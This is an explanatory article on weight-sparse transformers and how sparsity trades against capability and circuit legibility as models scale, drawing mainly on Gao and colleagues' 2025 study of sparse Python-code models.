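# The trade-off between weight sparsity, capability and circuit legibility as models scale

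## Weight sparsity, circuits and what is being traded

A weight-sparse transformer is a language model trained so that most of its weights, the adjustable numbers that connect its parts, are exactly zero. In an ordinary, or dense, language model, almost every weight is nonzero. Nearly all of its millions or billions of connections contribute something to an answer, which makes it hard to work out how the model arrived at it. Keeping most weights at zero leaves few enough connections that a researcher can trace some by hand. However, at a given size, a sparser model is worse at predicting what comes next in a text.

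Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's internals what algorithm it runs. As part of this work, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The sparser models used smaller internal mechanisms to do simple tasks, and widening the models both made these mechanisms smaller and improved prediction.

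Weight sparsity is the share of a model's weights that are exactly zero, so a 99% sparse model has 1 nonzero weight in 100. It depends on the number of nonzero weights, which researchers write as L0, and the total number of parameters, including zeros. Widening a model while holding L0 fixed raises only the total, which makes the model sparser without reducing its number of connections.

### The parts of a transformer

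A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the ones before it. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting values and everything earlier layers have added. Each number in the list is one residual channel. Small models have hundreds of channels, and large ones can have tens of thousands.

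Attention heads carry information between tokens. A head computes a query at the current token, and a key and a value at each token it can attend to. The match between the query and each key determines how much of that token's value the head carries to the current token.

Multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons process one token at a time. A neuron multiplies each channel by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a nonlinear function that mostly blocks negative totals. It then multiplies the result by another weight for each channel and adds it back to that channel. Weight matrices hold these weights, with one entry for every possible link, such as the link between a channel and a neuron. A zero entry means that the link does not exist.

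A circuit is the set of components and connections that carry out one behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traces one in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the paper attributes most of that ability to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

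A whole head is a coarse unit, though, with nearly 200,000 weights in GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues use much smaller units. Each node is a single neuron, a single attention channel (one number within a head's query, key or value), or a single read or write of a residual channel, and each edge is one nonzero weight joining two nodes. A circuit with one neuron that reads one residual channel and writes to one has three nodes and two edges.

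### Why dense weights are hard to read

At that level of detail, circuits in dense models tend to be too large to follow. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one network to compress five features (properties of the input) into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

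The directions to a pentagon's corners are not at right angles, so when one feature is present, its neighbours also appear faintly present. This interference is tolerable because rare features seldom occur together and the nonlinear function filters out small false signals. Larger spaces have far more room for features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

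It is less certain how much of this carries over to full-sized language models, as the 2022 paper acknowledged. Researchers regularly find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and superposition would explain them. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with enough dimensions for all its features can have them too. If the features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons, each neuron will still respond to a mixture of features.

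Interference also affects the weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, argued that when the features at both ends of a connection share space, the connections between them must share it too. Even someone who had correctly identified every feature would then find connections between unrelated ones. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found an example in a trained one-layer transformer. They multiplied the matrices between input and output to get each token's direct effect on each prediction. For the token "IN", the largest of these direct weights favours "utions" as the continuation, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Someone who examined the largest weights for "IN" first would therefore start with a spurious connection. This weight makes predictions worse whenever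 it affects them, but other paths through the model counteract it.

Even a useful weight in a dense model can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes this as the difficulty that sparse training addresses.

### What the zeros are for

In a dense model with 2,000 residual channels, roughly the width of most of the OpenAI models, a neuron reads all 2,000. To work out when it fires, one has to know what every channel carries and how 2,000 products add up. Looking only at the largest few weights is risky because hundreds of small contributions can outweigh them. If the neuron instead reads 4 channels, and each is simply on or off, there are only 16 possible inputs, and a person can write out the neuron's response to every one. The difference grows when tracing the neuron's inputs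 back through the model. Two steps back, there are 16 paths to check with 4 links per step, compared with 4 million with 2,000 links per step.

Four is an optimistic figure, since it is the minimum number of nonzero weights that Gao and colleagues let a neuron have during training. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, gives a few dozen connections per neuron, against thousands in a dense network. For 30 on-off inputs, the full list of input combinations would have about a billion rows. Sparse weights are therefore not enough to make a neuron readable unless the channels it reads also mean something.

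The hope is that limiting the number of weights will also lead a network to keep each concept in one place. Spreading a concept over fifty channels takes at least fifty weights to write it and more to read it back, so a tight weight budget favors concentrating it. This fits a conjecture from the 2022 work on superposition that a dense network is a noisy simulation of a much larger and very sparse one. Weight-sparse training is an attempt to build something like that larger network directly. The conjecture also helps explain why prediction gets worse when the network's size stays the same. Superposition lets a network fit more into limited space, and discouraging it loses some of that benefit.

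### Three kinds of sparsity

"Sparse" has other meanings in this field, and a model can be sparse in one sense and dense in another. Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on any one input. A neuron that fires on one token in a thousand may still take input from all 2,000 channels. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for studying dense models, rely on activation sparsity. They describe a model's activity as a handful of active features from a very large dictionary.

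When connections between features are sparse, most features have no direct influence on most others. A researcher can get this kind of sparsity without changing the model's weights. For example, *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* uses substitute features to stand in for the model's computation, and each one takes input from only a few earlier features.

Weight sparsity is a property of the model's own matrices, and it makes the connections between features sparse if we treat neurons and residual channels as the features. It is therefore a very direct way to ensure that interactions are few, but it requires training a new and expensive model. Gao and colleagues mainly constrained the weights, though they also imposed a mild activation sparsity by letting 1 in 4 activations be nonzero.

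Mixture-of-experts models are dense in the sense used for weight-sparse transformers, though the two are easy to confuse. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so most of its weights are unused at any moment. Those weights are still nonzero, and a neuron inside an active expert reads as many channels as it would in any other dense model.

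### Loss, circuit size and the frontier

Most of these experiments measure capability by pretraining loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token. Loss is given in nats (units of the natural logarithm), and lower is better. A loss of 2.0 nats means that the correct token gets a probability of about 13.5%, as a geometric mean over the text, and a loss of 1.8 means about 16.5%. Two models' losses are comparable only if they were measured on the same text, split into the same tokens. A low average loss does not guarantee that a model can do any particular job.

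The other quantity is circuit size. Researchers pick a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They then prune the model, switching off as many nodes as possible while it still performs the task to a set standard, and count the edges (in some studies, the nodes) in the circuit that remains. Circuit size is a proxy for legibility, which is how far a person or an automated reader can correctly say what the model's parts do. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a proxy. Even a ten-edge circuit is hard to understand if nobody can say what its nodes respond to, and a poor search will find a bigger circuit than the task requires.

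If we plot loss against circuit size for many models, the best available pairs form a curve called a frontier, along which one quantity can improve only if the other gets worse. The four models below are invented.

| Model | Total parameter count | L0 | Pretraining loss (nats) | Circuit size (edges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, narrow | 10 million | 1 million | 2.0 | 200 |
| B, narrow | 10 million | 250,000 | 2.3 | 50 |
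| C, wide | 40 million | 1 million | 1.8 | 100 |
| D, wide | 40 million | 250,000 | 2.1 | 25 |

Going from A to B zeroes three-quarters of A's remaining weights, which shrinks circuits to a quarter of their size and raises loss by 0.3 nats. This is movement along the frontier, because the choice between A and B depends on whether someone cares more about prediction or about reading the model. C has as many nonzero weights as A but four times as many weights in total, and it has smaller circuits and lower loss. D improves on B in both respects. C and D therefore shift the frontier, since they leave no reason to choose A or B.

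### When an extracted circuit counts as an explanation

Circuit sizes are meaningful only if the model actually uses the circuits. Researchers check this by ablation, which replaces a node's activation with a fixed value to see what depends on it. Wang and colleagues used the node's average activation rather than zero, the obvious choice, because zero gave noisy results. Later components may rely on a node's average output, which mean ablation preserves while removing the variation across inputs.

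A circuit is sufficient if the task survives the ablation of everything outside it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts this as a fraction:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the score on the task, M the full model, C the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ the model with every node ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model. On a similar measure, the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

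A circuit is necessary if the task fails when the circuit is ablated and the rest of the model is left running. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how models match verbs to their subjects, and measures necessity as the share of the preference for the correct verb that disappears under this ablation. Its test of sufficiency differs from the one above. It leaves the rest of the model running, gives the circuit the activations it would have had if a singular subject were plural or the reverse, and measures how much the choice of verb changes to match. Two papers can therefore both report that a circuit is 90% sufficient when they have measured different things.

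A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary when a model has redundant components. For example, if two identical circuits run side by side, either can produce the answer without the other. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead.

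Faithfulness is a stricter requirement than either test, because the extracted circuit must work the way the full model does as well as give the same answers on the task. (Some papers, including Wang and colleagues', use "faithfulness" to mean sufficiency alone.) The stricter sense matters because pruning searches for any small circuit that gets the answers right. Suppose one node pushes a prediction up by 3 and another pushes it down by 3. Pruning can drop both without changing the answer, although each had a large effect in the original computation. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found a mismatch between a sparse model and its pruned circuit. One attention head attended mainly to a person's name in the full model but spread its attention evenly in the circuit, which still chose the right pronoun.

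Causal scrubbing is a more demanding check. It replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values the node takes on ordinary text, and it swaps any two values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Gao and colleagues report that the OpenAI circuits do not fully pass it.

Even a faithful circuit is of limited use if the model can do very little. In the invented table, a fourfold widening at fixed L0 lowers the loss by 0.2 nats. Lowering A's loss from 2.0 to 1.0 would take five such steps, or about 1,000 times as many places for weights, even if every step helped as much as the first. The real models are small, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. It is unclear whether growth shifts the frontier far enough to reach a model worth using.

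## How the OpenAI study trained sparse models and measured circuit size

Plotting a frontier for real models requires a set of networks that differ mainly in width and number of nonzero weights, and a procedure that finds a small circuit in each network for the same tasks. Gao and colleagues developed both in a paper that OpenAI released in November 2025 and that later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

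### The model and its training text

The models closely resemble GPT-2. Most have 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels, and predict each token from at most the 256 tokens before it. Two larger OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base, generated the Python code for training. About 10 billion tokens of it are especially simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to the full range of Python. Gao and colleagues hoped that the simple part would let interesting circuits appear in small models, but did not test this. They trained some of the smaller models on that part alone. The vocabulary has only 2,048 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for GPT-2.

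Not every model follows the recipe exactly. The paper warns that settings changed during the project, which makes numbers from different charts hard to compare. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the guide to the released code, the 118-million-parameter model in which the team traced a circuit for closing strings is an older one, trained with a method that handled several values of L0 at once.

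### Keeping only the largest weights

Training uses AdamW, a standard optimizer. At each step, AdamW computes each weight's gradient, or how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on running averages of recent gradients. After each step, Gao and colleagues also keep only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero.

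Take a 4-by-4 matrix with a budget of four nonzero weights. The numbers are invented.

```
before the step             after AdamW                 after the cut
   0.8     0     0     0       0.7   0.1     0  -0.1       0.7     0     0     0
     0     0  -0.5     0       0.1     0  -0.4   0.1         0     0  -0.4     0
     0   0.3     0     0         0   0.2   0.1     0         0     0     0     0
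     0     0     0   0.6      -0.3   0.1     0   0.6      -0.3     0     0   0.6
```

AdamW leaves eleven nonzero weights, and the cut keeps the four largest in magnitude: 0.7, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.3. The weight in the third row shrank from 0.3 to 0.2, so the cut removes it and keeps a new connection in the bottom left corner instead.

If each row holds one neuron's input weights from the residual stream, the third neuron now gets no input, so it is dead and takes up space without contributing. The minimum of four nonzero weights per neuron, which also applies to attention channels, makes this less likely. In the small example, a minimum of one per row would keep the 0.2 and remove the −0.3 instead, leaving the total at four. The team came to doubt this rule because it raised the loss, had an unclear effect on legibility, and may preserve some irrelevant neurons that training would otherwise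 discard.

A weight that the cut removes can return in a later update, because AdamW still computes gradients and running averages for zeroed weights. However, the weight starts from zero each time, so a single update has to make it larger in magnitude than the smallest surviving weight. This may partly explain why the paper describes the search over possible connections as less efficient than it could be.

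Every matrix keeps the same fraction of nonzero weights, so training cannot shift nonzero weights from attention to the MLP layers, for example. The limit also covers token embeddings (each token's starting values in the residual stream) and biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums). Because the limit applies everywhere, the researchers can widen a model while holding L0 exactly constant, as the scaling experiments require.

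Size is an imperfect measure of a weight's importance, since a small weight on a very active channel can matter more than a large weight on a less active one. The team therefore compared cutting weights by size with a 2018 method that learns which weights to keep by adding to the loss a smooth penalty on the number kept. On a toy language task, the 2018 method had slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. It also tended to switch off all the weights when the penalty was strong, and the team had to cap the penalty's effect to make the method work at all.

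### Lowering the nonzero count gradually

Each model starts out dense. The number of nonzero weights then falls linearly over the first half of training and stays at its target for the second half. This schedule is meant to let the network find useful connections while many are still available.

Because the number of nonzero weights falls linearly, the proportional cuts are largest at the end of the decline. If the target is 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, half of the weights are still nonzero a quarter of the way through training. At 49% of the way, about 2% are, and the count then falls another twentyfold in the next 1% of the run. For the largest and sparsest models, the team got better results by stretching the decline over 80% of training.

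Gao and colleagues raise the learning rate, which sets the size of AdamW's updates, as L0 falls. They multiply an ordinary schedule, which climbs briefly and then declines, by 1/√L0. Going from fully dense to 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 makes this factor about 32 times larger, though the schedule's decline offsets some of the increase. They found that sparser models need larger learning rates, and that gradually reducing L0 brought no benefit without this adjustment. One possible explanation is that larger updates make it easier for zeroed weights to grow large enough to be kept.

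It is less clear how much the slow decline matters. The paper reports that reducing L0 over a large part of training helps substantially, but also that schedules which drop most of the weights in the first few steps reached a similar final loss. The choice of schedule would matter for bigger models, because a long dense phase gives up any savings that the zeros might bring.

Because of a bug, embeddings and biases went from dense to sparse within a small number of steps in the middle of training, instead of gradually like the other weights. The team kept the bug in the final recipe because fixing it made both loss and circuit size very slightly worse.

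### Other changes to the architecture

The largest addition is a bigram table, which stores how strongly each token predicts each possible next token. The model adds the current token's row to its final scores. Without the table, the attention and MLP layers would use up scarce weights on simple facts about which tokens follow which. The table is dense but easy to read, and removing it raised the loss. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries. Some models in the main experiment have an L0 of only 0.9 million, so L0 evidently excludes the table.

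The model uses mild activation sparsity, keeping only the largest quarter of activations at each kind of node. This limit applies to what a layer reads from the residual stream, its queries, keys and values, its neuron outputs, and what it writes back, but not to the stream itself. Some activation sparsity improved the frontier, but too much made it worse.

The sparse models rescale the residual stream before each layer with RMSNorm, which only divides by the stream's overall size, so a channel at zero stays at zero. GPT-2 also subtracts the average of all channels, which moves a channel at zero to some other value.

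The table below compares the effects of some smaller choices. In it, "attention sink" means a learned number that lets a head put most of its attention on nothing.

| Choice | Purpose | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the learning rate from zero over the first 1% of training | Stability at high learning rates | Omitting it made the best loss substantially worse, and a longer rise helped slightly |
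| Capping the size of the gradient | Stability | Essential |
| Attention heads with only 16 channels | Heads with a single meaning | Seemed to help, but makes hardware less efficient |
| Attention sinks, in some models | Cleaner attention circuits | Cleaner circuits, with little effect on loss |
| No information about token position, in most models | A simpler model | Roughly neutral for loss, though an earlier form of position information made attention patterns sparser |

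Most of the charts behind these findings plot only loss, for models 256 to 1,024 channels wide. They are good evidence about what helps a small sparse model predict code, but the evidence that a choice makes circuits more legible is often only the researchers' impression.

### Twenty tasks with two answers

To measure circuit size, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks. In each one, the model sees a piece of code and has to predict which of two tokens comes next. The examples come in pairs with opposite answers, so a circuit cannot do well by always favouring one token.

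In the string-closing task, the two versions of the code differ only in the quotation mark that opened the string. The bigram table can't distinguish them because it depends only on the latest token, which is the same in both. In another task, the code sets a variable to an empty set or an empty string and mentions it again some lines later. The next token should be `.add` for a set and `+=` for a string. In a third, the model must decide whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two, depending on how deeply the lists are nested.

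Many of the other tasks depend on a keyword in the code. For example, the model has to tell a `for` loop from a `while` loop, or `else` from `elif`. The team chose some of the answers so that each would be a single token with a clear meaning.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

A model with 8 layers and 2,048 channels has about 180,000 nodes, if it has four neurons per channel as GPT-2 does, so pruning cannot try every combination. The search instead gives each node an adjustable number τ between −1 and 1. The node is on when τ is positive and off otherwise:

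x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·x̄, where m = 1 if τ > 0, and m = 0 if not

Here x is the node's normal activation, x̄ is its average over the training text, and x′ is what the rest of the model receives. A node that is off therefore stays at its average. Each node's on/off setting is the same for every example and every token, so a node that matters at only one position is on everywhere. The model's weights do not change.

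The search then adjusts all the τ values to minimize

task loss + c·k

where k is the number of nodes that are on and c is the price of a node. In the initial settings c is 0.0001, so a node is worth keeping if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.0001 nats. The τ values start slightly above zero in those settings, which means that the search begins with the whole model and removes parts of it.

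Gradient methods can't optimize an on-off switch directly, because its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Moving τ from 0.30 to 0.29, for example, leaves the node on and changes nothing. The search therefore uses a surrogate gradient. It runs the model with the hard switch but computes gradients as if the switch were a smooth S-shaped curve. The slope of that curve gives a direction in which to move τ, even for nodes that are currently off. The result is only approximate, but at every target loss the learned switches gave much smaller circuits than the simpler approach of scoring each node by its estimated effect on the task and keeping the highest scorers.

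A further search then finds the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches the target. The standard target is a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the right answer. Choosing between the two answers at random would give a loss of 0.69 nats.

Before measuring that loss, Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift the circuit's output scores, because pruned models are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. The adjustment makes the target easier to reach. A circuit that always favours the right answer, but with only 60% probability, fails at first and can pass once its scores are scaled up. The full model may need additional nodes to produce that confidence, but rescaling provides it without adding those nodes to the circuit.

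The search has eight settings, including the penalty per node and the steepness of the S-shaped curve. An automatic tuner adjusts them separately for each combination of model and task, usually over 256 pruning runs. For 20 tasks, that is 5,120 runs per model, and OpenAI lists one set of searches with 768 runs per combination. Early runs tend to give poor circuits, and later runs much better ones. Even the better circuits still contain some nodes that a person can remove with almost no effect. The reported sizes are therefore upper limits on the true minimum, and comparing two models assumes that the search came about equally close to that minimum in both.

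### Why removed nodes keep their average

What replaces a removed node's activation affects which nodes count as part of the circuit. A common alternative, activation patching, uses the node's activation on the other example in the pair. In the task with sets and strings, both examples in a pair use the same variable name, so the nodes that carry the name forward would have the same activation in both, and patching them would change nothing. Activation patching would therefore leave these nodes out of the circuit, even though the model needs them to find the right variable.

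Fixing each node at its average over the training text removes the name and everything else that varies, so the nodes that carry this information have to be in the circuit. In early experiments, patching made good scores much easier to get, but the researchers found the circuits unsatisfying on inspection. Averaging has a drawback too, since a node that always contributes the same amount can be left out of the circuit without worsening the score. A circuit that passes this test can still be unfaithful, like the one with evenly spread attention in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

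### From circuits to a single number

The search minimizes the number of nodes, although the paper's main measure of circuit size is the number of edges. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that pruning edges directly would be better, but they chose nodes because the computation is simpler.

This mismatch matters most when comparing sparse models with dense ones. If a circuit in a dense model keeps 10 channels and 10 neurons that read them, it has 100 edges between them, even if some of those edges do nothing useful. In a sparse model, the same 20 nodes might have only a dozen edges. Part of the sparse models' advantage therefore comes from how circuit size is measured. Having fewer edges still makes a circuit easier to read, but the gap might be narrower if the search could also discard useless edges in the dense model.

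To get one number per model, the team takes the geometric mean of the edge counts over the 20 tasks:

circuit size = (E₁ × E₂ × … × E₂₀)^(1/20)

The geometric mean keeps one huge circuit from dominating the result. For three tasks with circuits of 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 370. But halving a circuit from 20 edges to 10 lowers the geometric mean by the same proportion as halving one from 2,000 to 1,000, and a model can score well overall while its circuit for a particular task is far too large to read.

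### What loss and circuit size leave out

The study measures capability as loss on held-out text of the same artificial kind as the training text, with the same small vocabulary, so the results cannot be compared directly with published losses for other language models. The study includes no standard coding benchmark, and the loss does not show whether any of these models can write a working function.

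The tasks are deliberately easy, with two possible answers and clear rules, and a person can guess a sensible algorithm roughly in advance. This makes them good for checking whether a circuit makes sense, but small circuits for closing strings and brackets are little help in estimating how large a circuit for planning a program would be. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large even under optimistic assumptions, because each node is such a small part of the model.

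## What happened to loss and circuit size as the sparse models grew

Gao and colleagues first compared a sparse model and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. They pruned both on all 20 tasks and averaged the circuit sizes. The dense model's circuits had roughly 16 times as many edges as the sparse model's.

This ratio stayed near 16 when the team repeated the search with looser and stricter targets than the standard 0.15 nats. The targets ranged from about 0.5 nats, where a circuit gives the right answer a typical probability of 61%, down to about 0.002 nats, where the probability is 99.8%. Stricter targets took more edges, but the researchers could make circuits as accurate as they liked by allowing more, so pruning can recover more than a rough version of each task.

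Two models with the same average loss could still be good at different things. The team separately compared losses on individual tokens and found a correlation of 0.93 between a sparse model and a dense one, and 0.94 between two dense models that differed only in their random starting point. Sparse and dense models therefore have high losses on mostly the same tokens, which makes it more reasonable to match them by average loss.

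The study measures circuit size in edges, so "16 times smaller" means 16 times fewer edges. The number of edges in a dense circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. If the sparse and dense circuits have similar shapes, the sparse circuit therefore has at most about four times fewer nodes.

The ratio comes from one pair of models, so it is a poor guide to the ratio at other sizes. Matching models by loss also leaves out the difference in computation, since a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of similar ability.

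### Removing only the circuit

Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse of the pruning test. They fixed the circuit's nodes at their average values and left the rest of the model running. The circuit is a tiny fraction of the model, but the model became far worse at the task without it. Removing larger circuits did only slightly more damage, which suggests that even the smallest ones contain most of what the task depends on.

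This differs from GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found backup heads for copying the name. The experiments are not equivalent, because Wang and colleagues removed one group of heads and the OpenAI team removed a whole circuit. Still, the sparse models don't seem to have a complete backup mechanism for these tasks.

The opposite test also partly answers an objection to mean ablation. According to the 2022 proposal for causal scrubbing, fixing nodes at their averages can put a model into states it never normally reaches and remove variation that the model relies on. Gao and colleagues reply that unusual states should hurt a circuit much more often than they help it, so this error would mostly make circuits look too large. They use the opposite test to reduce the risk that pruning has removed something important, though they do not think it eliminates that risk.

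Neither test shows that the circuit works the same way on its own as it does inside the full model. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori replicated the main results but found evidence that the circuit may work differently in the two settings.

### The frontier in the OpenAI models

To find out how the trade-off changes with size, Gao and colleagues trained models with L0 set to 0.9, 1.9, 3.7, 7.4 or 14.8 million. They also varied the total parameter count by changing the width while keeping the number of layers fixed. In the main chart, the total runs from roughly 10 million to 1 billion. A related chart with the same L0 values lists totals of 7.4, 29.7, 118.8, 475.1 and 1,900.5 million. Each total is about four times the one before, as expected if the width doubled each time, because doubling the width quadruples the size of a weight matrix.

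The models in Gao and colleagues' main chart have pretraining losses between about 0.9 and 1.3 nats. A loss of 1.3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 27% for the correct next token, and 0.9 nats to 41%. The models' average circuit size ranges from about 500 to 4,000 edges. Even 500 edges is a lot to read, though the simplest tasks need far fewer.

Lowering L0, the number of nonzero weights, made circuits smaller but worsened loss when the total parameter count was fixed. Widening the model at a fixed L0 made circuits smaller and improved loss, which shifted the frontier between loss and circuit size. In its plain-language account, OpenAI described the result as increasingly capable models with increasingly simple circuits.

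A developer who wants a much more capable model would probably raise both L0 and width. These changes have opposite effects on circuit size, so the net effect depends on the size of each. The table illustrates this with values from the charts. It assumes that the 475.1-million-parameter models have the usual 2,048 residual channels and that the smaller ones have half as many.

| Change | L0 | Total parameter count | Width | Channels that a neuron reads, on average |
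|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.7 million | 118.8 million | 1,024 | 32 |
| Lower L0 only | 0.9 million | 118.8 million | 1,024 | 8 |
| Widen only | 3.7 million | 475.1 million | 2,048 | 16 |
| Widen and raise L0 | 14.8 million | 475.1 million | 2,048 | 64 |

Keeping the percentage of zero weights constant does not keep the neurons equally simple. The model in the last row is exactly as sparse as at the start, with about 97% of its weights at zero, but each neuron takes input from twice as many channels because L0 has quadrupled while the number of neurons has only doubled.

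To keep an average of 32 channels per neuron, L0 can only double each time the width doubles, while the total number of weights quadruples. Ten times as many nonzero weights would then require ten times the width and a hundred times as many total weights. These figures are averages, and some neurons are dead, so the live ones read more channels than the table suggests. But the scaling gives one reason why a method that works well at fixed L0 could work less well when L0 has to grow.

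### Why extra width helps

Gao and colleagues give two reasons why widening at fixed L0 should help. First, the same number of connections is spread over more neurons and channels, so each has fewer, and a neuron in one circuit is less likely to also read from and write to many things the task doesn't need. Second, the model has more room to keep separate concepts on separate channels, which should make circuits smaller.

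The other reason is that a wider model can represent more functions with the same number of nonzero weights. In principle, it could copy a narrower model's connections and leave all the added weights at zero, or it could move some of those connections to the added weights.

We can count these options. If a model has N places and L0 nonzero weights, the number of ways to choose which places are nonzero is C(N, L0), the number of ways to pick L0 things out of N. The base-2 logarithm of this number is how many bits it takes to specify one choice. When L0 is a small fraction of N, it is approximately

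log₂ C(N, L0) ≈ L0 × log₂(eN / L0)

where e is about 2.718. As an illustration, take 3.7 million nonzero weights and place them first among 37 million places and then among 370 million:

- 37 million places: 3.7 million × log₂(27.2) ≈ 3.7 million × 4.8 ≈ 18 million bits
- 370 million places: 3.7 million × log₂(272) ≈ 3.7 million × 8.1 ≈ 30 million bits

The larger model has about 12 million more bits of freedom with the same number of nonzero weights. A model with only 37 million places for weights would need about 9 million nonzero weights, roughly two and a half times as many, to reach the same 30 million bits. In this limited sense, width can substitute for nonzero weights without adding inputs to each neuron.

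But another tenfold increase, to 3.7 billion places, would add only another 12 million bits. If the loss closely tracked the number of bits, each further improvement of the same size would take ten times as many places as the last.

We have no reason to expect the loss to follow it exactly, because most arrangements of weights are useless and training has to find good ones. The current training method searches inefficiently and leaves many neurons dead, so the wider models may be using only part of the available freedom. If so, better training could improve the frontier without more width.

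The experiments do not separate the two explanations, because widening a model at fixed L0 both reduces the number of connections per neuron and allows freer placement of the nonzero weights. Fewer connections might account for most of the change in circuit size, and freer placement for most of the change in loss.

### Activations that are mostly near zero

Circuit size does not measure whether the nodes mean anything. For some evidence on that, Gao and colleagues measured the kurtosis of the values in the final residual stream. Kurtosis is high when most values are close to the average and a few are very far from it, as in a channel that stays near zero except when it detects one particular thing. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3.

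Kurtosis rose when L0 fell and when the total parameter count rose. The chart plots the logarithm of average kurtosis on a scale from 2.25 to 4.25, which corresponds to averages of about 9 to 70 if the logarithms are natural.

Weight sparsity therefore produced some activation sparsity in the residual stream, where the researchers had not imposed any directly. They consider activation sparsity closely related to feature quality, so this fits the circuit-size result. But it is indirect evidence of better features, because a channel can be inactive most of the time and still respond to several unrelated concepts.

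### Reducing features to on and off

A different test, which gave a more awkward result, checked whether the strength of a node's activation matters. A full explanation of a node has to account for how strongly it activates, as well as when. If the strength does not matter, replacing the node's activation with just two values, one for "off" and one for "on", should not damage the circuit.

Gao and colleagues tried this on every node in the pruned circuits. For each node, they chose two values, ℓ and r, and replaced its activation x with

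ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise

To find starting values, they tried splitting each node's observed range at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way from its minimum to its maximum. For each split, they averaged the activations on either side, then kept the pair of averages that did the least harm. They then trained the circuit while gradually changing each node's response from its ordinary value to the sharp two-value step.

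All the circuits were pruned to the same task loss of 0.15 nats. After binarization, the chart's scale for average task loss runs from 0.25 to 0.50 nats. At those losses, the typical probability of the right answer falls from 86% to between 78% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%. Many tasks survived the change, but the circuits were noticeably less accurate on average.

Widening the models at fixed L0 generally made their circuits easier to binarize, although the results were very noisy. At a fixed total parameter count, circuits were easier to binarize when L0 was higher, even though lower L0 made them smaller.

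Perhaps a model with very few weights has to carry more information in the strength of each activation. The larger circuits in models with higher L0 may also have more spare nodes, so rounding errors in one node matter less. Gao and colleagues do not test either idea.

A node can fail this test and still be readable. One node in the list-nesting circuit has three levels, for being outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text so that the model attends more to recent tokens. Both are easy to describe, but the test penalizes them because they don't fit into two values, so it is also only a proxy for legibility.

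The table shows the direction of each result.

| Measure | Lower L0 at a fixed total | Greater width at fixed L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Worse | Better |
| Circuit size | Smaller | Smaller |
| Kurtosis of the residual stream | Higher | Higher |
| Task loss after binarization | Generally worse | Generally better, but noisy |

Widening the model improves all four measures. Lowering L0, the number of nonzero weights, improves two and worsens two, one of which is meant to measure legibility. The evidence that widening helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that fewer nonzero weights always make a model easier to understand.

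### More training and fewer active neurons

When Gao and colleagues trained sparse models on more text, the pretraining loss improved but the circuits generally got larger. Longer training, like raising L0, made the models more capable but less legible. It did not generally improve the frontier at the scale they tested.

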